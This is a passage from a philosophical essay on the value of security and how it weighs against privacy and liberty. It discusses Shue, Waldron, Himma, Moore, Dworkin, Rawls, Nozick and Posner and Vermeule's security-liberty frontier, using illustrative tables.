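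A harder case appears in the notes to *Basic Rights*, where Shue credits it to Mark Wicclair. Imagine a society that reliably protects everyone from torture but guarantees nobody any food. Its hungry members seem to enjoy their right against torture perfectly well. The point about coercion suggests the reply that a starving person may have to submit to anything, even pain, at the hands of whoever has the food. That reply works if such bargains are common there, but not if the police stop them. So the claim that no right can survive without the others is probably too strong. Shue's argument for physical security needs only the weaker claim that threats of violence undermine so many rights that anyone with a serious interest in rights will want protection from them.

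### The argument after September 2001

Shue wrote about the duties of rich countries to poor people abroad, but after the attacks of September 2001, his premise could serve a very different purpose. Waldron examines that premise in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)* (2009). When officials asked Americans to give up some rights for safety, one answer was that a brave country accepts some danger for the sake of its rights. This answer assumes that people could still have their rights in a more dangerous country. But if rights are worth nothing without security, people who give up security to keep their rights will lose both. An official could then defend wiretaps and detention without trial as protection for the rights they restrict.

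In *Safety and Security*, Waldron replies that even if security is a necessary condition of enjoying rights, it does not follow that security should have absolute priority. One reason is that meeting a necessary condition is worthwhile only if the other conditions can also be met. To visit the moon, for example, he would have to start astronaut training now, but he has no reason to train because he is never going. Likewise, a government that closes the courts and the newspapers until the country is safe may meet one condition of enjoying rights, but it removes others.

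Waldron also finds it perverse to value security only for the sake of rights and then devote all resources to security and none to the rights. A museum needs guards to stop thieves from emptying it, but it would be strange for a museum to spend its entire budget on guards and never open. Waldron thinks people need some balance between protecting a valuable thing and enjoying it, even if the enjoyment is sometimes precarious. The museum could reasonably let visitors in, although some of them might be thieves.

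He adds, in favour of security, that people value their physical survival for its own sake and will fight for their lives long after any hope of enjoyment or autonomy has gone. Treating physical safety as only a means to exercising rights would therefore be a mistake. But these people value life itself, so this does not show that security is a further good alongside life.

### Enjoying things securely

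Waldron proposes that security is partly a way of enjoying other goods. To enjoy her health or property *securely*, a person needs some assurance in advance that she will keep it. Someone who survives a long period of terror by luck turns out to have been safe, but he could not make use of his safety during that time. Daemen's *The Value of Security* (2024) starts from this idea of security as a mode of enjoyment.

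If people spent much of their time in sealed rooms to escape attack, very few might die. Waldron says this would not be security, because the residents would have lost the daily routines and ordinary hopes they wanted to protect. He also thinks people count certain legal procedures among the routines they value, such as the rule that police need a warrant before a search. If a government drops that rule in an emergency, some citizens will feel that it has disrupted the way of life it set out to defend.

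The concept of security risks becoming so broad that it covers everything. In *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs* (2010), Waldron says he must avoid both a concept tied too closely to physical safety and one so broad that it no longer helps people see what they are trading for what. He keeps physical safety at the centre and adds to it. Isaac Taylor draws the boundary differently in the abstract of *Security*, where he locates the value of security mainly in protecting individual autonomy. A threat, physical or not, would then count as a security matter if it endangers people's ability to run their own lives. The value of infants' security would need another explanation, because infants cannot yet run their own lives.

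People can judge a measure without deciding exactly what "security" covers, though, as long as they specify which good it will make more secure. The claim "this will make people more secure" is incomplete until it names that good, as in "this will make people less likely to lose their savings," which critics can check.

### Enabling value

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's term "enabling value" fits personal security well. Without some physical security, a person has no life to lead, or at least very little chance of a good one. But security alone would hardly make a life worth living. Someone who spent eighty years unconscious in a guarded vault would be about as safe as anyone could be, yet we would have no reason to envy him. People who call security intrinsically valuable often point out that nobody can live well without it, but this shows only that security is necessary for a good life,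 as sleep is.

Most of what people call "security" is not indispensable, however, because its value depends on the value of what it protects. Security of life has enabling value because everything else a person might do requires being alive. Security of a stamp collection protects the stamps and enables very little. Security can even be bad. Strong defences around a hospital's computers are welcome, since patients could die if someone interfered with the heart monitors, but strong defences around a fraud ring's computers help the ring to rob people. This variation is what one would expect if security is a meta-value. The value of national security varies in the same way, since it can protect citizens or endanger them.

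### Adding up what a measure does

If security matters because of what it protects, there is a simple way to express the worth of a security measure. As Herington uses the word, a measure changes a person's security in a good by changing the probability that she will enjoy it. To find what the measure is worth to her, take each good that it affects, multiply the value of the good by the change in the probability that she enjoys it, and add up the results:

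worth of the measure = sum, over all goods, of (value of the good × change in probability of enjoying it)

Suppose a city wants to store the movements of every mobile phone for ten years so that detectives can trace violent criminals. For one resident, Elena, the records would raise the chance of getting through the decade without being killed or maimed from 0.980 to 0.985, but lower the chance of keeping her movements private from 0.95 to 0.80. Say she values avoiding death or maiming at 1,000 units and keeping her movements private at 20. The gain is 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 units and the loss is 20 × 0.15 = 3 units, so the scheme leaves her better off by 2 units.

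Now suppose a future city government might use the records to find out who goes to opposition meetings. This lowers Elena's chance of being able to take part in politics without official pressure from 0.990 to 0.987. If political liberty is worth 800 to her, the additional loss is 800 × 0.003, or 2.4, and the scheme now leaves her slightly worse off.

| Good | Value | Change in probability | Contribution |
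|---|---|---|---|
| Life and limb | 1,000 | +0.005 | +5.0 |
| Privacy | 20 | −0.150 | −3.0 |
| Political liberty | 800 | −0.003 | −2.4 |
| Total | | | −0.4 |

The numbers are invented, and real ones would be much less exact. The scheme's gains and losses balance if the loss to political liberty is 0.0025, which no city could distinguish from 0.003. The example still shows that a small, easily overlooked risk to a very valuable good can matter about as much as a large, obvious loss of a less valuable one. An official who considered only crime and privacy would have approved the scheme.

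Elena's table has no row for security because each row already records a change in her security *of* something. Suppose a supporter of the scheme adds a good called "security", gives it a value of just 100, and notes that the scheme raises it by 0.005. That adds 0.5, and the total goes from −0.4 to +0.1. But the first row already includes this gain, so the supporter has counted Elena's better chance of survival twice, once as life and limb and once as security.

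People can make the same mistake with enabling value by giving life 1,000 for itself and then a bonus for everything it makes possible. What life makes possible is a large part of why it deserves 1,000, so the bonus counts much of that value twice. If 1,000 is too low, the solution is to raise it and explain why.

Some effects that people associate with security do deserve their own rows. If Elena knows about the scheme and sleeps better, her calm is good for her whether or not the scheme works. If she starts taking evening classes because she is no longer afraid to walk home, she has gained the classes. A better chance of survival may help bring about these goods, but they are separate from it. Any unease she feels at knowing that the city has a record of where she has been also deserves its own row.

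The first row also has to include any danger the measure creates. In July 2005, British police mistook Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent Brazilian electrician, for a terrorist suspect and shot him dead at a London underground station. Waldron observes that Britain's anti-terrorist measures, which included instructions to use deadly force, had made him radically less safe. For some residents of Elena's city, the first figure could be negative if the records are likely to lead armed police to their homes by mistake. Her table leaves them out. Adding her gains to their losses would raise a question of fairness between people, which is one of Waldron's objections to the image of balancing liberty against security.

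### A minimum of security

The formula gives security a lot of weight where people are in danger of losing something precious. People who appeal to Shue's argument often go further and wrongly infer that, because all rights depend on security, any increase in security serves all rights.

In the town with the gang, people start holding meetings again once the police have broken up the gang. Suppose the chance of an attack at any given meeting is now one in 100,000, and the council could halve it by searching everyone at the door. The searches would not let people exercise any right they could not already exercise. They might still be worthwhile, because being attacked is terrible and halving the chance of it is a real gain. But the gain is a slightly lower risk of injury, and the council should not describe it as saving free assembly, free speech and everything else that depends on not being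 beaten.

Shue asks for a reasonable guarantee against standard threats, and a town can provide that without pursuing every further reduction in risk. Kiper, defending Shue against critics who say that basic rights demand too much, describes these rights as a minimal threshold. An official who says that there are no rights without security is therefore right about a country where militias control the roads, but the claim is a poor argument for a fourth camera at a quiet railway station.

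A defender might answer that enjoyment comes in degrees. Shue does say that people who lack security cannot enjoy their rights *fully*, if at all, and a woman who nervously watches the door during a meeting seems to enjoy her right less than fully. But the losses from security measures also come in degrees. People who must give their names at the door may take part less freely too. One then has to compare two partial losses, and the fact that security is a precondition of rights no longer settles which is worse.

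The minimum level of security may also be hard to identify, and it may differ from person to person. A member of a group that extremists have threatened may need a guard outside the hall before she can attend a meeting, while her neighbour could attend without one.

Gains near the minimum can be worth more than they look. Ava, the woman with the heart defect, has a 70 per cent chance of surviving each year. A drug that raised this to 75 per cent would increase her chance of living another ten years from a little under 3 per cent to a little under 6. She would want it, but she still could not sensibly begin a ten-year project. A second drug that raised her yearly chance to 99 per cent would give her about a 90 per cent chance of living ten more years, and she could train as a doctor. A third that raised her yearly chance to 99.9 per cent would increase her ten-year chance to about 99 per cent.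 It would be well worth taking, but it would make much less difference to what she could plan. The second drug benefits Ava both by giving her more years and by making long projects possible, and any table of benefits to her should list the long projects separately.

### Liberty and privacy as goods to secure

The Fourth Amendment to the American Constitution protects the right of the people to be "secure in their persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches by officials. Lazarus (2015), in *The Right to Security*, likewise includes arbitrary arrest, detention and coercive interrogation, along with attack and loss of life, among the things everybody wants to live without fearing. Waldron remarks that people who demand civil liberties are often demanding security in this sense. People want to be secure in the privacy of their homes and in their religious freedom, and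 may want this as much as they want to be secure from burglars.

Liberty and security can still conflict. If the police are allowed to enter any house at will, they may catch more murderers, and people will be safer from murder but less secure in their homes. Calling both of these "security" does not remove the conflict. Waldron thinks that people who believe in a trade-off can restate it as one between the security of liberty and the security of physical safety, and that trying to stop them would be playing with words. The trade-off in Elena's table takes this form, since her scheme makes her life more secure and her privacy and political liberty less secure.

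The restatement still matters because "security against privacy" sounds like a contest between something vital and something optional. Once we describe each side as protecting a good that might be lost, the value of security supports both. Anyone who thinks people should be able to count on keeping what they value has a reason to resist the scheme as well as a reason to support it.

The body that guarantees basic rights can also threaten them. Woodward (2002), in *Shue on Basic Rights*, argues that Shue's reasoning implies a right to a world government, since nothing less could guarantee everyone's basic rights. But such a government would need coercive power, and its existence would undermine other rights that follow from the same reasoning. The argument therefore implies rights that nobody could guarantee all at once. Even if one doubts the claim about world government, the same difficulty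 arises in a single town. Police strong enough to protect a meeting from a gang are strong enough to break it up. Abuse of police power is serious and common in many places, and courts and elections can remedy it. That makes it a standard threat by Shue's definition, so people need a guarantee against it too.

Lazarus criticises broad conceptions of security as a "meta-right", from which other rights supposedly draw their strength, and argues for a specific and narrow right instead. There is good reason to keep the *right* narrow. If the state had a duty to make every good as secure as possible, it could cite that duty in support of almost any power it wanted. Security can still be a meta-value, since a value can give officials a reason to act without giving them a duty or a licence to do so.

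### Other preconditions

People need more than physical security to enjoy their rights. In the notes to *Basic Rights*, Shue says that each basic right is necessary to all other rights, basic or not. He counts some liberties as basic, including freedom of movement and political participation. To see why participation is necessary for security, suppose a dictator protects everyone from violence but allows nobody to question him. His subjects are safe only as long as he chooses to protect them. If he changes his mind, they have no way to object, so they never had a guarantee of physical security.

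Privacy can also protect other values. If others knew a person's every thought and action, she would find it hard to make up her own mind about anything controversial, because she would always have an audience. Some privacy therefore seems indispensable to moral autonomy, and so to a good life, even if privacy is not good for its own sake. Privacy can also be necessary for physical security. A woman who has fled a violent husband is safe only while he does not know her address. If a clerk leaks it from a government database, her husband could find and kill her.

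If security and liberty are each a precondition of the other, that alone cannot put either one first. Which to protect first depends on which is failing, as it does when a doctor has to choose between treating a patient's heart and lungs. Few people would deny that losing one's life is worse than losing one's privacy, since the dead have no privacy and people under surveillance are still alive. But hardly any policy involves a choice between the two. Most make a small change in the chance of one loss and a change, often larger, in the chance of the other.

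Some privacy is indispensable, but its defenders, like defenders of security, have to accept that this does not make all of it indispensable. A student who shows her passport to a cloud company before renting a computing cluster still has plenty of privacy in which to think and make decisions, so the check does not destroy her autonomy. She could still object to the company keeping a copy for ten years, or to officials being able to read what she said about her research. The strength of these objections depends on what somebody could do to her with those records.

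## Whether either status lets security override privacy and liberty

If security, liberty and privacy depend on one another, anyone who wants to put security first needs a further argument, and Himma offers several. He argues against the belief that the right to privacy is absolute, so that nobody may infringe it for any reason. He quotes an interview in which a candidate for the US Congress said this of privacy and several other constitutional rights. Himma thinks people come to this view because they call rights "inviolable". Rights are inviolable by definition, since to *violate* a right is to infringe it without justification, but an infringement can still be justified. A police officer who shoots a gunman to save a hostage infringes the gunman's right to life without violating it.

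Himma has little trouble showing that privacy is not absolute. His more ambitious claim is that security outranks it.

### Means and ends

His main argument is roughly this:

1. People value informational privacy only as a means to other things.
2. They value continued life, bodily integrity and financial security as ends in themselves.
3. What people value only as a means is less important than the end it serves.

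Therefore security is more important than privacy.

To support the first premise, Himma says that he does not hide his dirty-blond hair, because nobody is likely to use the information against him. He would want to hide a high genetic risk of disease, because an employer might refuse to hire him. He cannot think of any fact about himself that he wants to keep private for its own sake. He adds that other writers have also explained privacy by what it makes possible, such as intimate relationships (Charles Fried) or autonomy and self-respect (Edward Bloustein).

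Even the philosopher Adam Moore (not the G. E. Moore of the isolation test), who defends privacy, comes close to granting this premise. In *Toward Informational Privacy Rights*, he imagines a peeping Tom who watches a woman undress in a world that contains only the two of them. Tom keeps no recording and has nobody to tell. Moore says we may have to conclude that Tom does nothing wrong, apart from trespassing on her property. Many readers will disagree, but suppose the premise is true.

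The conclusion still does not follow, because the third premise compares a means only with *its own* end. If privacy matters because it makes intimacy and autonomy possible, it follows at most that privacy ranks below intimacy and autonomy. To place it below security, Himma would need the stronger claim that anything valued only as a means is less important than anything valued as an end. That claim is false, since a vaccination is only a means but matters more than the pleasure of a warm bath.

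In any case, the third premise is doubtful when the means is indispensable. A diabetic woman's insulin is valuable only because it keeps her alive, but if she has no substitute, taking it away is as bad as taking her life. Himma could reply that her life is still what *ultimately* matters. That is true, but it explains only why the insulin is valuable, not how much she loses without it.

The second premise is really about life and health. Himma defines physical security as a person's interests in the "healthy continuation" of her own life and her community's, so what he calls security is largely what Herington would call the goods that security protects. If security is instead the probability of keeping those goods, it is not an end just because life is one. Privacy and security then both protect other things, and Himma has compared privacy with what security protects. That comparison does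 not show that security itself matters more than privacy.

Financial security fits especially badly with the idea that security is an end in itself. Himma's own example of something with purely instrumental value is money, and if money is only a means, it is hard to see how being safe from losing it could be an end.

The argument also doesn't apply to liberty, because Himma thinks people value liberty for its own sake, as they value life. His argument is relevant to a law that makes a cloud company copy a student's passport before renting her a computing cluster, but not to a law that makes the company turn her away. He also accepts that people may speak less freely online if they think someone is tracking them. In such cases privacy protects liberty, which he counts among the objects of our most fundamental rights.

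### Intuitions, polls and contracts

Himma also appeals to what people would choose. He says that if someone credibly threatened his life, health or finances and connected him to a lie detector, he would truthfully answer any question about himself. He expects nearly everyone would do the same, and he is surely right. But a traveller who hands over her wallet at gunpoint also prefers her life to her money, and her preference does not entitle anyone to take the wallet. In Himma's example, a person gives up his own secrets to escape a grave threat to himself. Security programmes seldom offer that choice, and they often take information from some people to protect others.

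His other example is better in this respect. A psychologist learns that a patient is very likely to commit a murder, and Himma thinks she may disclose this to prevent the murder. Few would object to putting one person's life ahead of another's privacy here. But the danger is serious and specific, and the psychologist has good evidence of it.

The polls Himma cites help his case less. In a Harris poll of October 2004, 67 per cent of Americans favoured closer monitoring of bank and credit card transactions and 60 per cent favoured a national identity system, but only 39 per cent wanted the government to expand its monitoring of mobile phones and email, and 56 per cent opposed it. We would expect these results if people judged each measure separately instead of applying a general ranking. Himma thinks critics of such measures mainly doubt that they work. Perhaps so, but supporters may likewise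 think a measure takes away very little of their privacy. Himma concedes that, without a way to match up interests of comparable rank, these intuitions show only that privacy is not absolute.

He then turns to classical social contract theories of why governments have authority. Hobbes and John Locke both imagined people agreeing to obey a government to escape a dangerous life without one. Locke said that the purpose of government was to protect property, but Himma argues that this was because people need property to survive and fight over it when it is scarce. On Himma's reading, security is the main reason for having a state, so it must outrank privacy.

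But the reason for founding an institution need not outrank everything else. A town sets up a fire brigade to protect people from fire, but firefighters may not enter any home they like to inspect the stove. Locke himself saw the danger of giving a protector too much power. In a passage Moore quotes, he mocked the idea that people would guard against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". Himma grants part of this, saying he would rather live without a government than under one that tortured him.

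He also points out that these theories, like the US Constitution, do not expressly name privacy among the things a state must protect. But he traces the idea of a separate right to privacy to an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. Hobbes, Locke and the framers could hardly have listed a right that nobody had yet distinguished from property and other rights.

Himma's last argument, which resembles Shue's, is that security deserves stricter protection than privacy because people who are afraid to leave home cannot make much use of their privacy rights. He admits that a prerequisite is not obviously more important than what it makes possible, though he finds the conclusion reasonable. But people's need for some security in order to use their privacy rights does not justify continuing to increase security by restricting privacy.

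### What Himma's priority leaves undecided

Himma does not think that security always takes precedence. If it did, a government would be justified in sacrificing all privacy for the slightest gain in security, which he considers obviously wrong. He says, for example, that it would be impermissible to disclose the most private information of a thousand people to save one person from a badly bruised leg.

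His considered principle is that, other things being equal, a security interest defeats a privacy interest if it is as important among security interests as the other is among privacy interests. Saving an innocent person's life ranks at the top of security interests, and keeping one's most intimate secrets ranks at the top of privacy interests, so the secrets may be revealed if nothing else would save the life.

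Most real conflicts are not so neatly matched. Suppose that publishing a thousand people's medical records would save one roofer from a broken leg that would keep him off work for months. The injury is serious but well short of death, and the records are very private. Himma's principle does not settle this case because, as he admits, he has no full ranking of the interests within each value, no method for adding them up across people, and no way to calculate how likely a measure is to work. He also allows that some conflicts may have no correct answer.

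The most serious problem is how to rank a small reduction in risk. Suppose that reading everybody's private letters would cut each resident's yearly risk of murder from five in a million to four. If this gain ranks at the top of security interests because life is at stake, it defeats even the most important privacy interests, and a tiny gain in security justifies reading everyone's letters after all. If it ranks near the bottom because the change is so small, then its rank depends on the size of the gain, and "security trumps privacy" adds nothing to an ordinary comparison of gains and losses.

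The gain may not be trivial, either. In a city of ten million people, it would be about ten lives saved a year. At step 5 of the argument for a restriction, someone has to judge whether those ten lives are worth the privacy of ten million people's letters. With his qualifications, Himma supports only the weaker version of step 2, on which security has great weight, and he gives no reason to skip the later steps.

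### Adam Moore's reply

Moore wrote for the same 2007 symposium as Himma. A later volume, *Privacy, Security and Accountability*, includes Himma's chapter "Why Security Trumps Privacy", followed by Moore's "Why Privacy and Accountability Trump Security". The two disagree less than their titles suggest. In the symposium, Moore calls rights "presumptively weighty" rather than absolute, and he would give the police a warrant if they had good evidence that a murder would take place at a suspect's home the next afternoon.

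He thinks much more highly of privacy, which he defines as control over access to oneself and to information about oneself. He argues that people need it to live well, which would give it enabling value. Some of his evidence comes from animals. When the researcher John Calhoun let well-fed rats breed freely in a quarter-acre pen, their numbers levelled off at 150, because fighting disrupted maternal care and few of the young survived. The same area could have held 5,000 rats in separate pens.

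Himma answers Moore's point about rats by saying that a need for physical space is not a need to control information, which rats cannot understand. He once felt uneasy in a tightly packed crowd at a concert, although nobody there was learning anything private about him. This is a good answer, but Moore also cites more relevant evidence, Alan Westin's conclusion that every society has some form of privacy. Himma replies that what counts as private differs between cultures. However, a universal need can be met in different ways, as everyone needs to eat although cultures differ in what they count as a meal.

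Moore also criticises three common arguments for putting security first. One, which he calls "just trust us", is that officials mean well and deserve the benefit of the doubt. Moore replies that the American government interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and that the FBI later ran a covert programme against American citizens. In March 2007, newspapers reported an audit which found that the FBI had arranged to ask telephone companies about more than 3,000 numbers, often without a subpoena or even an open case. These examples show that good intentions are a poor substitute for outside checks, although they do not show that officials usually abuse their powers.

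Another argument is that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. Solove (2011) says in *The Nothing-to-Hide Argument* that the most compelling form of this argument treats the privacy interest as generally minimal, so security is bound to outweigh it. Moore replies that small intrusions add up. A file combining years of purchases, calls and journeys can reveal a great deal, even though a shop's record of one purchase reveals little.

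Moore also asks us to imagine officials searching the body cavities of a man who has passed out drunk. The search does him no harm, and he may have nothing to hide. Almost everyone would still object, and Moore thinks this is because we are more confident of the right than of nearly any calculation of costs and benefits. The example is powerful, but it involves handling someone's body. It is less clear that people would object as strongly to a computer scanning their phone records, and Moore's verdict on the peeping Tom suggests that some unnoticed watching may be harmless.

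The third argument is that security takes priority whenever it conflicts with privacy. Moore objects that this would permit massive violations of privacy for small and perhaps temporary gains in security. He adds that whoever provides security needs power over the rest of us, and that such people are not saints. The first objection refutes an absolute priority for security, which Himma also rejects, but the second applies even to his moderate version. Himma compares the security a measure provides with the privacy it takes away, while Moore insists on also counting what the protectors might do with their new power. *Privacy, Security, and Government Surveillance* (Moore 2011) describes critics of surveillance who consider governments far more dangerous than criminals and terrorists. The danger from governments can belong in the calculation even if it is smaller than these critics believe.

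Privacy can also provide security directly. Moore mentions the dispute over encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. America's National Security Agency worried that criminals would use it to hide their communications. But companies and government departments also need encryption to protect themselves against spies, so a law that weakened it could reduce both privacy and security.

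Moore wants the authorities to show good grounds for an intrusion, obtain a judge's approval, and eventually open the whole process to public scrutiny. He says that when clear and credible evidence shows a substantial threat, the burden of justifying an intrusion is low, however extensive it is. Himma could accept most of this large concession. They would still disagree, mainly about who has to produce the evidence and who gets to judge it.

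### Dworkin's trumps

Himma and Moore both treat privacy as a right. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps because he thought a right defeats an ordinary appeal to the general good. If the government could silence a speaker whenever most people would be slightly happier without him, his right to speak would give him little protection. Himma accepts this view and holds that good consequences alone can never justify infringing a right, so it matters to his case that security is also a right.

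In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin allowed a government to limit a right on three grounds. The values behind the right may not really be at stake in the case. The right may conflict with someone else's right. Or respecting it may do far more harm than society accepted when it granted the right, as in a catastrophe.

Officials who appeal to security usually claim that rights conflict. Dworkin warned against inventing a right of "society" or "the majority" to create such a conflict, since that right would be the general good under another name. His test was whether an individual could demand the protection on her own behalf, whether or not most of her fellow citizens joined her.

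A woman whose former husband has threatened to kill her passes this test easily. She can demand that the police protect her, even if her neighbours do not care. But suppose that nobody has threatened her, and that storing everyone's phone locations would lower her yearly risk of being murdered by one in a million. She hardly seems to have a right to insist on the scheme. If nobody has such a right, the case for the scheme rests on adding up small benefits to many people, which is the kind of reason that a right is supposed to override.

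A defender of the scheme can answer that the ten people it would save each year in a city of ten million are real, even though nobody can name them in advance. This is a serious reply, and ten deaths are more than an inconvenience to the majority. But if this reply were enough by itself, every policy that saved a few lives would involve a conflict of rights, and rights would almost never serve as trumps in Dworkin's sense.

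### Liberty for the sake of liberty

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it. He argued that people behind this "veil of ignorance" would be cautious and pick the option whose worst outcome was least bad, a rule known as maximin. He thought this would lead them to put equal basic liberties first.

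Himma uses the same rule to defend security. Suppose people behind the veil have to decide whether to accept a law that lets officials secretly read library records to catch terrorists, and cannot tell whether it would work. Without the law, the worst outcome is that terrorists kill them. With it, he says, the worst outcome is that the state finds out they have been reading something embarrassing. They would therefore accept the law, even though Himma modelled it on a provision he considers one of the most "knuckleheaded" in the PATRIOT Act.

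Himma's explanation is that we know more about terrorists than people behind the veil do. A better explanation is that he has left out the worst outcome for privacy. A later government could use a list of what people read to find its opponents and imprison or kill them. Once we include this possibility, both options have a terrible worst outcome, and maximin no longer clearly favours the law. Himma himself doubts that Rawls meant people to test individual laws in this way.

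In such conflicts, Rawls himself would let a government restrict a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty, not to make people richer or happier overall. A restriction that applies to everyone must strengthen the whole system of liberties they share. A restriction that leaves some people with less liberty than others must be acceptable to those with less. He thought, for instance, that a state could conscript soldiers only if defending liberty, at home or abroad, required it.

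Rawls still allowed a government to limit even liberty of conscience to protect public order, because people need order to pursue their aims, whatever these are. He allowed this only when the government reasonably expects, based on evidence and reasoning that everyone can accept, that public order would otherwise suffer. He called the government's right to maintain order and security an "enabling right".

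Security has a stronger claim under this rule if it is a meta-value than if it is good for its own sake. Beauty may be good for its own sake, but a government that banned demonstrations to keep a square beautiful would be sacrificing liberty for something else, which Rawls forbids. If security were a separate good like beauty, banning demonstrations to increase it would be wrong for the same reason. If security is a meta-value, however, its worth comes from the goods it protects, which include liberties. When police close the square for an afternoon because someone has planted a bomb there, they restrict the freedom to assemble so that people can assemble there safely the next day.

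That still doesn't give officials a general licence to restrict liberty. The police can defend closing the square for an afternoon, but closing it permanently would end the freedom to assemble there that they were meant to protect. A restriction must also protect a basic liberty. A government could not ban a newspaper to protect its country's lead in AI, for example, unless it could show how losing that lead would endanger people's liberties.

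The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1973 that basic liberties conflict with one another, and that the instruction to seek the most extensive system of liberty does not settle which of them matters more. The problem is acute for security because Rawls, in his revised edition, counted freedom from physical assault among the basic liberties. People can then defend almost any measure against violence as serving liberty. Rawls's rule excludes some reasons for a restriction, but someone still has to compare the liberties a measure protects with those it restricts.

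Rawls's rule also covers only basic liberties, and he did not count an unlimited freedom of contract among them. A student who cannot rent a computing cluster may therefore have no complaint under it, unless the refusal also restricts something like her freedom of speech.

### Violating rights to protect rights

Robert Nozick rejected even some restrictions that protect rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued against a "utilitarianism of rights", the view that a society should minimize the total number of rights violations. Suppose a mob, enraged by a crime, is about to burn down part of a town, and officials could calm it by punishing a man they know to be innocent. On this view, they should punish him, because violating his rights would prevent the mob from violating the rights of many others.

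Nozick thought that they must not. For him, rights are "side constraints", or limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of protecting rights. He argued that a society is made up of separate people, each with only one life to live. The innocent man gets nothing in return when others benefit from his punishment. (Nozick left open whether such constraints hold even when a catastrophe is the alternative.)

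This challenges anyone who treats security as a meta-value and then adds up its effects. In the example of Elena and the phone records, both the gains and the losses were hers. If the city instead weighs her gains against a neighbour's losses, and the scheme violates the neighbour's rights, Nozick would say that no net benefit could justify it.

How much this rules out depends on which rights people have. Nozick followed Locke in starting from rights to life, liberty and property and, as Himma notes, did not name privacy. But rights over one's body and possessions can protect much of it. Moore imagines a man who goes out in a suit that hides everything about him, including his age and sex. Since the suit is his, nobody may pull it off to find out who he is. The same reasoning protects letters in a locked desk, but it gives less protection to a phone company's records of its customers' calls,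 unless the company has promised to keep them confidential.

Nozick did allow people to protect themselves from risk by prohibiting dangerous activities, but he sometimes required them to compensate those they restricted. He discussed an epileptic man whom others forbid to drive, although he might never have caused an accident. Driving is an ordinary activity that matters a great deal in people's lives, so Nozick held that those who forbid it for their own security must compensate the man for the disadvantage. They would owe no compensation to someone they stopped from playing Russian roulette on strangers.

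On this view, security can justify a restriction, but the people it makes safer may have to compensate those it restricts. Suppose a government barred the student from renting a cluster because it considered people from her country a higher risk on average. If the ban seriously set back her career and she had never meant any harm, she would have a claim to compensation, perhaps supervised access to a cluster elsewhere.

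## Weighing security against liberty

If security does not automatically take priority over liberty, a government has to decide how much liberty to give up for a given gain in safety. The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule offer a general theory of that decision in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), which they wrote in response to the threat from al-Qaeda.

### The trade-off thesis

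Posner and Vermeule represent each possible policy as a point on a graph. In *The Social Cost Frontier*, Blackman (2011) explains that the horizontal axis measures liberty and the vertical axis measures security, meaning the state's ability to protect people. A smooth curve, the "security-liberty frontier", slopes down from maximum security with no liberty to maximum liberty with no security. No available policy lies beyond the curve.

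Vermeule (2014) argues in *Security and Liberty* that a government on the frontier cannot increase liberty or security without reducing the other, but a government below it can improve both by changing its policy. Suppose a country is choosing among four policies for checking railway passengers, each scored for liberty and security.

| Policy | Liberty | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional spot checks | 90 | 40 |
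| Bag scanners | 70 | 70 |
| Hand searches | 60 | 60 |
| Scanners and named tickets | 40 | 85 |

Hand searches are below the frontier because scanners are better for both liberty and security. A country that searches by hand can gain more of both by switching to scanners. After that, it has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

The best point on the frontier depends on how much weight liberty and security each get. If a point of liberty is worth as much as a point of security, scanners alone are best, with a total of 140. If security counts three times as much, adding named tickets is best, and if liberty counts three times as much, spot checks are. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the policy. Posner and Vermeule say that the best point depends on what people in the society value, and that a government should pick the one that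 gives the population the most welfare overall. The frontier can also move, because a new threat can make every level of liberty more dangerous and a better scanner can make it safer.

Posner and Vermeule would let the government choose the point on the frontier between security and liberty. In the excerpts in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), they argue that in an emergency judges should uphold any measure that has a rational basis, which in practice means nearly every measure. They use "rational and well-functioning" to describe a government that makes no systematic errors of thinking, aims at everyone's welfare, and is as willing to restore liberty after an emergency as it was to restrict it. Such a government, they say, will already be on the frontier when the emergency begins, and judges, who have less information and expertise, are unlikely to find a better point.

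Few people would want judges to overrule a government like that, but real governments may not meet the description. A person can therefore accept the security-liberty frontier and still reject judicial deference. Posner and Vermeule accept that governments make mistakes, but claim that they do no worse in emergencies than at other times and that judges would not improve matters. One reviewer of *Terror in the Balance* accepts that officials fighting terrorism are as well-intentioned as other officials, but still wants judges to check that each measure is reasonable, as they do with other agencies. Leonov (2017) rejects deference when constitutional rights conflict.

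Vermeule thinks everyone should accept that there is a frontier at which any gain in security requires some loss of liberty. He says critics do not refute this thesis by pointing out that many policies fall below the frontier, because the thesis allows for such policies. He is right, but the thesis is then too weak to support any particular restriction. Someone who wants to restrict liberty must also show that the government has no way left to improve security without doing so. According to a Brennan Center review, Posner and Vermeule doubt that American policy leaves room for such improvements. That is a factual claim, and the graph of the frontier provides no evidence for it.

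A smooth curve can also mislead. *On trading off security and liberty* (2011) suggests that at some point, perhaps where a government starts watching its own citizens without warrants, a modest gain in security might require a drastic loss of liberty. The essay adds that officials can seldom tell whether they are on the frontier, and concludes that people should lean towards keeping the liberties they have. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify that lean, since nobody can be sure that dropping a security measure is safe either, but it is a good reason to examine each step separately.

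### A new threat

The best-known criticism of weighing security against liberty is a 2003 essay by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, reprinted in *Civil Rights and Security* (2017). It examines the claim that the September 11 attacks called for a "new balance" between liberty and security.

He first makes the claim precise. He defines risk as the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. In his example, people on 10 September were content with a level of liberty they thought carried a risk of 10. They could have had less liberty and a lower risk, or more liberty and a risk of 15, but they wanted neither. The next day they learned that their existing liberty carried a risk of 30. If 10 was the most they were willing to bear, they must give up some liberty to be consistent.

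Waldron points out that people facing a new threat could just as consistently keep their liberty and accept the higher risk, though this would take more courage. Someone who refuses a risk of 15 to gain extra liberty can consistently accept that risk to keep the liberty they already have.

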